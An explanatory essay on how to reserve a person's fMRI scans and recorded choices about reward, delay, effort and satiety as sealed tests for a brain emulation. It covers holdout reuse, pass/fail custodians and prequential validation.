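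Levy and colleagues had also asked participants to make occasional purchase decisions about the same items during the scan, which may have led them to treat every picture as an offer. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) avoided this by showing 100 snacks, three times each, to people who had not eaten for four hours and did not know they would later have to choose. Eight of the 35 participants moved their heads too much, which left 27. After the scan, each person made 50 choices between two snacks, and no snack appeared in more than one pair.

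For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 48 pairs, used it to predict the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted every choice. Because the test snacks were always new, the model could not succeed just by recognising a particular snack's brain pattern. Its predictions were significantly better than guessing for just over half of the participants, with an average accuracy of 68.2 percent. For the rest, accuracy was below 60 percent. The 68.2 percent figure is probably a little too high because it averages only the people for whom the method worked.

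In both studies, the method failed for about half of the participants. Experimenters should therefore use early fitting sessions to check whether the woman's responses to pictures predict her choices. If they do, her responses to pictures of new items are good recordings to reserve. If they don't, her scanner time would be better used for something else.

### Money, food and company

Engineers who fit an emulation to choices about money could reserve recordings of choices about food or time with friends. The difficulty of this test depends on whether the brain values different rewards in the same place. *Monetary, Food, and Social Rewards Induce Similar Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer Effects* cites evidence for both. Some studies find a shared scale. Others find that social rewards activate a network for thinking about other people and money activates the front part of the ventromedial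 prefrontal cortex.

*The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* describes an experiment in which people in a scanner considered snacks, consumer goods, daily activities and proposals to protect the environment. All four activated the same brain areas, with no statistically detectable difference. This is weak evidence of a shared scale of value, because the activation was the average response to seeing anything and resembled a known attention network. Signals that follow people's trade-offs are better evidence. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues against a common currency of value, but it reports one study in which the rear part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for pictures of attractive faces.

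The exchange rate between rewards is worth reserving because tests that use only one kind of reward can't detect an error in it. Suppose a chocolate bar was worth 3 dollars to the woman but is worth 6 dollars to the emulation. The emulation could still rank every snack and make every choice between sums of money as she did. The error would appear only in a choice such as 5 dollars or the bar, where she would have taken the money and the emulation would take the bar.

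### Wanting, liking and effort

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull towards getting a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food, but still show the facial expressions of enjoyment when an experimenter puts something sweet in their mouths. An emulation could similarly reproduce the woman's old pleasantness ratings without being motivated to act on them.

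Effort tasks test wanting more directly, for example by measuring how hard a person will squeeze a grip for a reward. They can also expose the fault described in the earlier discussion of degeneracy, where the simulated reward neurons respond twice as strongly as the woman's did but a wrong blood-flow setting hides the difference in the scans. Suppose effort becomes unpleasant in proportion to the square of the force, and the woman would squeeze at up to 50 percent of her maximum for 5 dollars. If the reward counts for twice as much in the emulation and effort is equally unpleasant, the emulation's limit will be √2 times higher, or about 71 percent.

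*Distraction decreases rIFG-putamen connectivity during goal-directed effort for food rewards* describes an experiment that measured wanting and liking separately. Participants worked for sweet and savoury snacks in the scanner while doing a second task. They then left the scanner and ate one of the snacks until full, starting with a portion that supplied 10 percent of their energy needs. Before and after the meal, they tasted both snacks and rated how much they wanted and liked each. The engineers could reserve a session like this to check whether the emulation's effort, wanting and liking change as the woman's did.

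### Eating one food until full

When people eat a lot of one food, it becomes less pleasant to them than foods they haven't eaten. *Savoring Satiety* calls this sensory-specific satiety and notes that it does not depend on how full a person is overall. It would make a particularly good test because it changes what a person wants within an hour or two, and the food she did not eat provides a comparison:

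shift = (change in response to the eaten food) − (change in response to the other food)

If the woman is tired or in a bad mood that day, or becomes drowsy in the scanner, the effect on her responses will probably be similar for both foods and largely cancel out. The test therefore avoids much of the unreliability between sessions that Mattoni and colleagues found.

Some brain signals follow the change closely. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a neuron in a macaque's orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. As the monkey drank glucose until it wanted no more, the neuron's response to glucose fell to zero, but its response to blackcurrant juice hardly changed. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* adds that brain imaging has also found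 effects of satiety in the human orbitofrontal cortex, but that earlier stages of taste processing do not show them.

Not every reward signal passes this test. *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation* examined an EEG response that researchers commonly use to measure reward processing. After participants ate one of two foods, their ratings of it fell more than their ratings of the other food, by an estimated 1.9 points for pleasantness and 3.1 points for desirability, but the EEG response showed no corresponding drop. An emulation that never tired of any food could therefore match this signal perfectly, so the signal fails the second condition, however reliable it is.

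The main drawback of the satiety test is that nearly everyone loses interest in a food after eating enough of it. Passing would show that the emulation's wants depend on the state of its body, but not that they do so in the way the woman's did. To show that, the emulation would have to match the size of her drop in interest more closely than it matches other people's. The engineers also need to simulate a full stomach, and a mistake in that simulation could make a faithful emulation fail the test.

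### Learning, drugs and electrodes

A reward prediction error is the difference between what a person receives and what she expected:

prediction error = outcome − expected outcome

Chase, Fournier and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Dynamic Fluctuations across Time when Examining fMRI Test-Retest Reliability*, scanned 37 healthy people twice, about a week apart, as they played a 24-round guessing game. An upward arrow meant an equal chance of winning a dollar or nothing, so the expected outcome was 50 cents. Winning gave a prediction error of +50 cents, and getting nothing gave −50 cents. A downward arrow meant an equal chance of losing 50 cents or nothing.

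In the first session, activity in the right ventral striatum tracked the prediction error. A week later it tracked the error significantly less, and now tracked the value that the arrow promised. People whose value signal grew more tended to show a larger drop in the error signal. The standard theory of reward learning predicts this shift, since the response gradually moves from the reward to the cue as the cue becomes familiar. The usual measure of reliability counts such a change as noise, and reliability was very low in the striatum. It was much higher in the visual cortex, so poor scans are unlikely to fully explain the low reliability in the striatum.

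An emulation of the woman's brain as it was when she died would remember the guessing game. If the engineers gave it the game again, a faithful emulation should respond like someone who has played before, so it could wrongly fail a comparison with her first session. They should compare it with her last session, or give it new symbols and see whether it learns them as quickly as she learned hers.

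A scan after a dopamine drug would test a system that the connectome describes poorly. But like the drug scans used in *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network*, it could easily test only a general rule about brains. The woman would need a drug session and a placebo session, and the ordinary difference between two days might be as large as the drug's effect. A doctor would also have to judge whether the drug was safe for her, because she may be old or ill. If she takes such a drug anyway, recordings made before and after a dose on the same day would be more useful than a special experiment.

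Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons and the currents around them, so their recordings can be used without the uncertain forward model for blood flow. But most people will never have these electrodes, because surgeons implant them only for medical reasons, such as finding where a patient's seizures begin, and choose the locations for the same reasons. If the woman had electrodes in a reward region, those recordings would be among the best to reserve.

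### Does the signal represent value at all?

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that what researchers call value signals may not represent value. By value they mean a quantity that the brain calculates for each option on a single scale and then compares. Researchers can infer this quantity only from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it. They list attention, arousal, surprise, planned movements, how vigorously a person acts, and the identity of the item among these influences.

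They also argue that people and animals can choose without calculating values. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learning program that adjusts only its tendency to take each action may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then always earn the maximum, but nobody could tell from its strengths that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

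People sometimes behave like these programs. Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which participants learned about one pair of options that sometimes brought a gain and another pair that sometimes brought a loss. When they were then offered the worse option from the first pair or the better option from the second, participants tended to choose the one from the second, apparently because they had learned to prefer it within its own pair. If they had compared the values of the two, they would have chosen the other, because the option they took could bring a loss but never a gain.

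The brain recordings are ambiguous too. In one early study of monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. These responses seem to reflect the comparison more than what each reward is worth. In the same region, activity rises with value in some neurons and falls in others, and most show no relationship with value.

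*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* reports a study in which people chose between different combinations of two milkshakes. Activity in the ventral striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex rose with how much a person preferred a combination. It did not differ between combinations the person liked equally, as it would have if it signaled the identity of the drinks. When the same people bid money for the drinks, the related activity appeared in other regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum. Engineers who had fitted an emulation to recordings from one task, choosing or bidding, could therefore reserve recordings from the other as a test.

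*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* defends value more directly, arguing that once researchers have found neurons that reliably track the values inferred from choices, they can use those neurons as a separate measure of value. Hayden and Niv doubt this, because if the neurons and the choices disagreed, nobody would have an independent way to decide which showed the true value.

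Causal evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortices matter for motivation, but it does not show that they represent value on a single scale. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt monkeys' choices. Knudsen and Wallis, in *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, write that people with damage there have specific problems making decisions, and *Economic and social values in the brain* links damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with apathy and lack of initiative. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that experiments that damaged or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex gave conflicting results.

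A faithful emulation should reproduce the woman's attention and arousal as well as her values, so a clear mismatch counts against the emulation whatever the signal represents. A match is harder to interpret, because an emulation might become alert at the same offers as she did and still want different things.

The engineers can reduce this ambiguity by reserving recordings for which the explanations predict different results. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* points out that studies using only rewards can't separate value from salience, which is how strongly something good or bad demands attention. Winning 30 dollars is more valuable and more salient than winning 5, while losing 30 is more salient but less valuable than losing 5. If salience depends only on the size of the sum, it correlates perfectly with value across a set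 of gains, but the correlation is zero across gains and losses of the same sizes. An emulation whose "value region" tracks arousal could match the woman on every gain but would rank the losses in the wrong order.

Experimenters should also vary which button selects which offer, so that a planned movement isn't mistaken for a preference. Hayden and Niv propose a more demanding test, in which two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together should produce about the same response as a single offer of 0.2. They also suggest changing people's preferences without changing what a reward is worth, for example by showing them the reward more often. This should leave a pure value signal unchanged. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex has changed in experiments of this kind, which supports their case. The engineers can still use the result, because a faithful emulation's activity should change as the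 woman's did.

### Sealing choices and scans together

The woman's choices help define her value signal. If the engineers reserved the scans from a session for a test but fitted the emulation to the choices she made during that session, the test would look independent but would largely repeat the fit to her choices.

Brain scans can also leak information about choices. Smith and colleagues could predict some people's choices from scans made before those people knew they would be choosing, so an emulation fitted to a session's scans may already contain information about its choices. Response times, ratings, eye movements and the experimenters' notes also reveal preferences. The safest rule is to reserve either everything from a session or nothing.

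Even sealing a session does not help much if its offers also appear in a session used for fitting. Participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment changed their minds on only 9.3 percent of repeated choices. If the woman was equally consistent, her choices on Monday would predict about 91 percent of her choices between the same items on Friday.

The engineers can avoid some of the circularity by comparing the emulation's simulated scan with the woman's real scan for each offer, without estimating a discount rate. They would still need to withhold her choices from calibration, because fitting the emulation to them would give it information about which offers should produce the larger responses.

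### Behaviour as a check in its own right

The woman's choices are also a test, and in some respects a better one than her scans. Given the consistency figure above, a perfect emulation that was as changeable as she was would agree with about 91 percent of her choices. Price and star ratings, which aren't specific to her, predicted about 65 percent of choices in Webb and colleagues' analysis, and brain activity alone predicted fewer. Wrong preferences in an emulation would therefore probably show up sooner in its choices than in its simulated scans. Choices are also much cheaper to record, and the woman could make them at home on many different days.

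Besides which option the emulation picks, the engineers can compare how long it hesitates, how hard it works, when it gives up, and how often it changes its mind. They can also check its mistakes. If the woman preferred an option that could only cost her money, as people did in the experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, a faithful emulation should make the same error rather than choose more sensibly.

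*Digital Twin Brain* (Takahashi, Soda and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a behavioural score can mislead. The researchers built models of 228 people from resting scans, fitted them to the first half of the recordings from two tasks, and tested them on the second half. The models matched 94 percent of choices in a task with emotional faces and 90 percent in the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. But both tasks have right answers, so a model that always answered correctly would match most people most of the time.

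The models also predicted who would be fast or slow, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.85, which is better evidence that they captured differences between individuals. But each person's average speed in the first half might have predicted their speed in the second half about as well. Neither task measured what people wanted. Choices between rewards are more useful here because they have no right answer that every competent model would give.

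Behaviour cannot replace the scans, because a program trained on the woman's past choices could imitate them without any of her motivational processes. If an emulation matches her sealed choices but not her sealed scans, it may reach the same decisions in a different way, or its forward model may be wrong. If it matches the scans but not the choices, the fault probably lies between its reward regions and its actions.

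### An illustrative plan for ten sessions

Nobody appears to have published a protocol for reserving recordings of a person's motivation to test an emulation. Linssen and Koene say there is no standard set of tests for an emulation's network activity or behaviour. The tests they suggest cover memory, language, planning, social understanding and mystical experiences, but not how hard a person will work for a reward.

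The illustrative plan below assumes that the woman can visit the scanner ten times before her death. At the pace of Mattoni and colleagues' study, the visits would take about a month, so every recording would be recent.

| Session | What the woman does | How the engineers use it | What a failure would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | Chooses between money now and up to 30 days later; looks at snacks, then chooses between them | Fitting | Wiring, equations or a search that cannot reproduce even known data |
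| 5 | Rests, watches flashing patterns, squeezes a grip as hard as she can for no reward | Fitting the blood-flow model and simulated body | Errors outside the reward system |
| 9 | Makes similar choices with new sums and new snacks | Choosing between candidate emulations | A fitting method that overfits |
| 3 | Considers gains and losses of money, with delays of up to 180 days | Sealed | The wrong discounting formula, or arousal in place of value |
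| 6 | Chooses between money, food and time with friends, then squeezes the grip for each | Sealed | Wrong exchange rates between rewards, or wanting that is too strong or too weak |
| 8 | Works for two new snacks, eats one until full, then works for both again | Sealed | Wants that do not respond to the state of the body |
| 10 | Repeats offers from sessions 3 and 6, then learns which new symbols bring rewards | Sealed | Abnormal learning from rewards |

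Sessions 3 and 6 include offers for which the engineers could not predict the woman's responses just by extrapolating from the fitted offers. The exponential emulation from the earlier example would fit 30-day delays almost perfectly and fail at 180 days. Session 5 measures her strength without offering her anything, so that a weak simulated hand does not look like a lack of motivation in session 6. Session 10 repeats earlier offers so that whoever scores the test can estimate the noise ceiling from two days. If her responses to the same offers barely agree across the two days, the test of her scans is too weak to use, and the engineers will have to rely on her choices.

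The plan spreads the sealed sessions over the month because holding them all at the end would make a fault in the emulation hard to distinguish from a gradual change in the woman. Several people of her age with similar discount rates should complete the same sealed sessions to provide a comparison with strangers. The plan leaves out a dopamine drug because testing it would take up two sessions and the results would probably be hard to interpret.

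The engineers could build a better emulation by fitting it to all ten sessions, including the long delays, the losses and the effort task, instead of sealing four of them. The person who will have to live as that emulation might prefer this. A compromise is to record more behaviour outside the scanner and fit the emulation to some of it, as long as those choices do not repeat or closely resemble the sealed offers.

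## What happens after the reserved recordings are used?

The engineers can't replace the four sealed sessions with new recordings, because the woman has died. Once they open a session, they can't seal it again.

### What withholding costs

Studies that predict brain activity give a rough idea of the loss. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used scans of three people who each listened to about 95 podcast stories, or 20 hours. They fitted models that predict a person's scans from the words in a story. Each tenfold increase in the number of stories raised the models' score by 122 percent, and the relationship was close to logarithmic. If an emulation fitted to one session scored 1 and followed the same curve, its score would be

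score = 1 + 1.22 × log₁₀(number of sessions fitted)

| Sessions fitted | Score | Loss compared with fitting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 | none |
| 8 | 2.10 | 5% |
| 6 | 1.95 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 22% |

Sealing four sessions would lower the score by about 12 percent. Nobody knows whether an emulation of motivation would follow a curve measured with podcasts. The loss could well be larger, because the engineers deliberately sealed sessions that could not be predicted from the others. Such sessions make better tests, but the emulation would probably also gain more from being fitted to them.

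Other people's recordings are a poor substitute for more recordings of the same person. Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, combined 498 hours of recordings from 84 volunteers and trained programs to identify features of the picture a person was seeing. Accuracy rose with the amount of recording per person, without reaching a plateau, but adding more people helped little. *TRIBE* (2025) describes a model that predicts the brain scans of people watching videos. Training it on four people together rather than separately raised its score only from 0.29 to 0.31.

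The simplest remedy is to record more while the woman is alive. Banville and colleagues estimate that time on an ordinary research MRI scanner costs very roughly $935 an hour, so four extra two-hour sessions would cost about $7,500.

### Should the engineers hold anything back?

Some hydrologists have argued against reserving data when calibrating models of river flow. In *Time to Update the Split‐Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022) tried 50 ways of dividing the records of 463 river basins in the United States, according to the earth science magazine Eos. They found that the most robust choice was to calibrate to all the available data and skip validation. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, had also found it more robust to calibrate to the full record.

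*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) advises against randomly splitting a dataset into one part for building a model and another for testing it. If the dataset is small, splitting it leaves too little data to build a good model or to test one. If it is very large, the model will hardly overfit, so the test adds little. The paper recommends fitting the model to all the data and estimating its accuracy by cross-validation or similar methods.

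These are good reasons to fit the emulation to all the woman's recordings if the engineers already know their procedure works. But Shen and colleagues could rank their 50 schemes only because they scored the finished models on a separate testing period, so their evidence that other modellers need not hold back data came from data they had held back themselves. New river measurements and hospital admissions can also expose a poor model later. The woman's emulation would go on making choices, but nobody could compare them with hers.

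Cross-validation on the fitted sessions would not replace the reserved test, because even the emulation that discounts exponentially would do very well on more 30-day offers.

Whether sealing the recordings is worthwhile also depends on what the engineers would do if the emulation failed the test. If they would run it anyway, sealing reduces its accuracy for no benefit. If they would repair it or postpone running it, an accuracy loss of around 12 percent seems worth accepting to find out that it wants the wrong things.

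### How a test wears out

Suppose the emulation fails on session 3 because it chooses 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in 180 days. The engineers study the woman's choices from that session, change the discounting circuit and rerun the test, and the emulation passes. Session 3 is now calibration data. Session 10 repeats some of the same offers, so it can show whether the repair fitted the noise in session 3, but not whether the new circuit is right about other long delays. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense once information from it has reached the modeller.

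A test also wears out if the engineers never see the recordings and learn only whether each emulation passed. Suppose they submit 20 useless variants, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If a faithful emulation would pass with probability 0.8 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.05, a pass on the only attempt multiplies the odds that the emulation is faithful by 0.8/0.05, or 16. With up to 20 independent attempts, an unfaithful emulation would pass at least once with probability of about 0.64, so a pass multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

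Reporting exact scores makes the reserved recordings less reliable as a test than reporting only passes and failures, because engineers can use the scores to guide their changes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this problem with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. They kept features that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out examples was over 63 percent, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 percent on new data. Engineers would make the same mistake if they kept every change that raised the emulation's score on the reserved recordings.

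The error grows quickly when each new question depends on earlier answers. After k such questions about n data points, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n), according to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017). If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the error grows only in proportion to √(log k / n), according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). With 400 trials and 100 questions, the two errors are 0.5 and about 0.11, ignoring constant factors.

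### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The engineers could use it to check how many of the woman's choices an emulation matches:

1. The engineers submit an emulation, and the program calculates the share of choices it matches in the fitted sessions and in the sealed ones.
2. If the two shares differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with random noise, it reports only the share for the fitted sessions.
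3. If they differ by more, the program reports the share for the sealed sessions with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The engineers learn very little about the sealed choices when an emulation has not overfitted, and when it has, the noise hides the influence of any single trial. In the pure-noise simulation, Thresholdout prevented overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 percentage points.

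Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the true value until the budget runs out. However, to test 20 emulations to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of one, the engineers would need about 1.1 million sealed trials under the published theorem. If they instead tested each emulation on a fresh batch of trials, a standard bound gives about 6,700 in total. Both numbers are far larger than the few hundred choices the woman made.

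Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their simulation. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that such guarantees beat fresh batches only when both the dataset and the number of tests are large. The guarantees are this demanding because they must hold even against an analyst who is trying to overfit. Rogers and colleagues developed a less pessimistic method that improves on fresh batches with smaller samples, but it also needs a separate holdout.

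Thresholdout also fits the woman's recordings badly because its proof assumes that the held-out trials are independent draws from one source. Hers come from a few days, and her mood on each day affects all of that day's trials. The sealed sessions contain different kinds of offers from the sessions used for fitting. A gap between the two shares might only mean that the sealed offers were harder to predict, and each gap would use up some of the budget.

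### A custodian who answers only pass or fail

For small datasets, it is more practical to give the sealed sessions to an independent custodian, who tests each emulation and tells the engineers only whether it passed. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that gives only yes-or-no answers. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), by Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration, develops similar rules for medical software that its makers keep updating.

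The rule is simplest if the custodian stops testing after the first pass. Engineers making a sixth attempt then know only that the first five failed. They would have built the same emulation for any sealed recordings on which those five failed, so they can't have fitted it to the details of these particular recordings. The chance that any of 20 unfaithful emulations passes by luck is therefore at most 20 times the chance for one. To keep the total to at most 5 percent, the custodian sets a pass mark that each unfaithful emulation would reach only 0.25 percent of the time.

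A stricter pass mark also makes a good emulation more likely to fail. The table uses the earlier example's noise ceiling of 0.71 and its expected score of 0.5 for the unfaithful emulation.

| Independent trials | Pass mark for 20 attempts | Chance that a perfect emulation fails an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.80 | 86% |
| 220 | 0.63 | 2% |

With 220 trials, the protection has very little downside. With 30, the pass mark is above the noise ceiling, so the custodian would usually reject a perfect emulation. The rule guards only against luck, so an unfaithful emulation that truly matches the sealed recordings well will pass however few attempts the custodian allows.

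Engineers who are told only that the emulation failed don't learn what to repair. After a failure, the custodian could release one whole session for them to study and keep the rest sealed. With four sealed sessions, the custodian could do this three times and still have one left for a final test. But each session in the plan tests something different. If the engineers used the satiety session to repair the emulation's response to food, none of the remaining sealed sessions could test whether the repair worked.

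The custodian should also hold the pass marks and publish the number of attempts. These precautions fail if the engineers already know what happened in the sealed sessions, for instance if one of them ran the scanner. An emulation that worked well enough to talk might remember those sessions and could tell the engineers about them, so they should not ask about the sessions before the test.

### Testing first and refitting afterwards

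Once an emulation has passed, the engineers could recover the lost accuracy by repeating the fitting procedure on all ten sessions and running the result. They would then be running a different emulation from the one that passed.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of the models a procedure would produce from many datasets, not the error of the particular model fitted to the available data. They found that the same applies when a researcher splits the data, tests a model and then refits it to all the data. Passing such a test therefore supports the engineers' procedure more directly than it supports the refitted emulation.

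Bates and colleagues don't think refitting after a split is a practical concern in their setting. Linear regression usually has a single best fit, and extra data changes it only slightly, but an emulation could have many best fits. Wischnewski and colleagues fit one person's scans 30 times and got very different parameters. Refitting an emulation could similarly produce one that matches all ten sessions but wants different things from the version that passed the test.

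The engineers can reduce this risk by starting the refit from the tested emulation's parameters and limiting how far those parameters can change. They can then give both versions many choices the woman never faced. If the two disagree about how long to wait for a reward or how hard to work for it, the engineers have no unused recordings left to check which is right, and running the tested version may be safer. Even if the two agree, nobody has tested the refitted emulation's motivation against data not used to fit it.

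### Predicting each session before fitting it

Weather forecasters use each observation twice, first to test a forecast they have already made and then as new data for their model. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, built a general approach to statistics on this idea and called it prequential, short for "predictive sequential". *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) repeats one of Dawid's examples, a Chicago forecaster who made 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. The forecast probabilities closely matched how often the events happened.

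The woman's engineers could do the same if a custodian released her sessions one at a time:

1. Fit the emulation to session 1.
2. Predict her choices and scans for the offers in session 2, and lodge the predictions with the custodian.
3. Open session 2 and score the predictions.
4. Refit the emulation to sessions 1 and 2, then predict session 3.
5. Continue until all ten sessions are part of the fit.

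Each session after the first is used once as a test and then added to the fitting data. As *Prequential Analysis* explains, no observation contributes to its own forecast. The procedure needs ten fits, compared with 126 in the earlier example of nested cross-validation. It also allows repairs, because a change made after session 3 is still tested on session 4.

The engineers have to predict whole sessions, because a program that only repeated the last scan would forecast the next one well. The Fudan team's algorithm predicts only single scans.

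The early predictions come from an emulation fitted to very little data, so only the last few are informative about the final version. The final version is also fitted to session 10, which leaves no session to test it. The order of the sessions matters too, because the woman eats until full only in session 8. If the emulation predicts that session wrongly and the engineers correct it, no later session can test its corrected response to being full.

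A deeper limitation comes from what Dawid calls the weak prequential principle, under which a judge should consider only the forecasts and outcomes, not the method behind the forecasts. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he describes the prequential principle as rather vague. Ignoring the method is sensible for weather, where people care mainly about whether it will rain. But a program that merely imitated the woman's choices and scans would then score the same as a faithful emulation, so the test would not show whether the emulation reproduced her motivational processes.

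### Validating the procedure on other brains

The engineers could also fit the emulation to all ten of the woman's sessions and test their procedure on somebody else. Collins and colleagues recommend a similar method for data from several hospitals. Researchers fit a model to the data from all but one hospital, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital.

If the engineers had already used the same procedure to emulate 20 other people, and all 20 emulations had passed tests against sealed recordings, the procedure's true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The woman might also differ from the others in a relevant way. For example, her brain might be less well preserved, or years of medication might have altered her dopamine system. Without sealed recordings of her own, the engineers could not tell whether her emulation had failed.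 This approach also means that the earlier people bear the disadvantage of having recordings withheld from calibration, and the first person to be emulated would have no predecessors.

In animals, researchers can record a brain first and then map the same brain. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the brain emulation nonprofit Carboncopies Foundation, describes how the MICrONS project recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex while the mouse looked at images, then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. The post *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* recommends collecting matched maps and recordings from several individuals of species with fewer than a million neurons, to test methods that predict activity from structure.

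Researchers can reserve far more recordings from an animal than from a person. They can also feed the animal until it is full or give it a dopamine drug, then check the emulation's predictions. Success would be good evidence that the procedure can recover basic wanting from a brain. It would not test whether the procedure can recover how the woman weighed money against friendship or a reward six months away, or whether it can work with BOLD scans instead of recordings from individual neurons.

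Synthetic brains can come with a complete answer key, unlike the brains of people or animals. In the Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, software grows virtual brain tissue and produces the data a microscope would collect from it. Contestants try to reconstruct the working circuit from these data. The organisers know every connection and its function, so they can score the reconstruction on its structure, its activity over time and whether it performs the original's task. The tissue becomes more complex with each level. In December 2025, the foundation wrote that the challenge was approaching its launch and that nobody yet had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

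The organisers of such a challenge could build several hundred synthetic brains with known but different motives, simulate scans of each, and let the engineers fit emulations to some of the scans while the rest stay sealed. They could then count how often an emulation with the wrong motives still matched both the fitted and the sealed scans. These results would replace the guesses of 0.90 and 0.1 in the earlier odds calculation.

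The counts would apply to the woman only as far as her brain resembles the synthetic ones. Synthetic tissue contains only what its designers put in, and a reconstruction method may succeed because it was built on the same assumptions. If the designers left out the slow effects of dopamine, a method that ignored dopamine could get a perfect score and still produce an emulation of her with the wrong wants.
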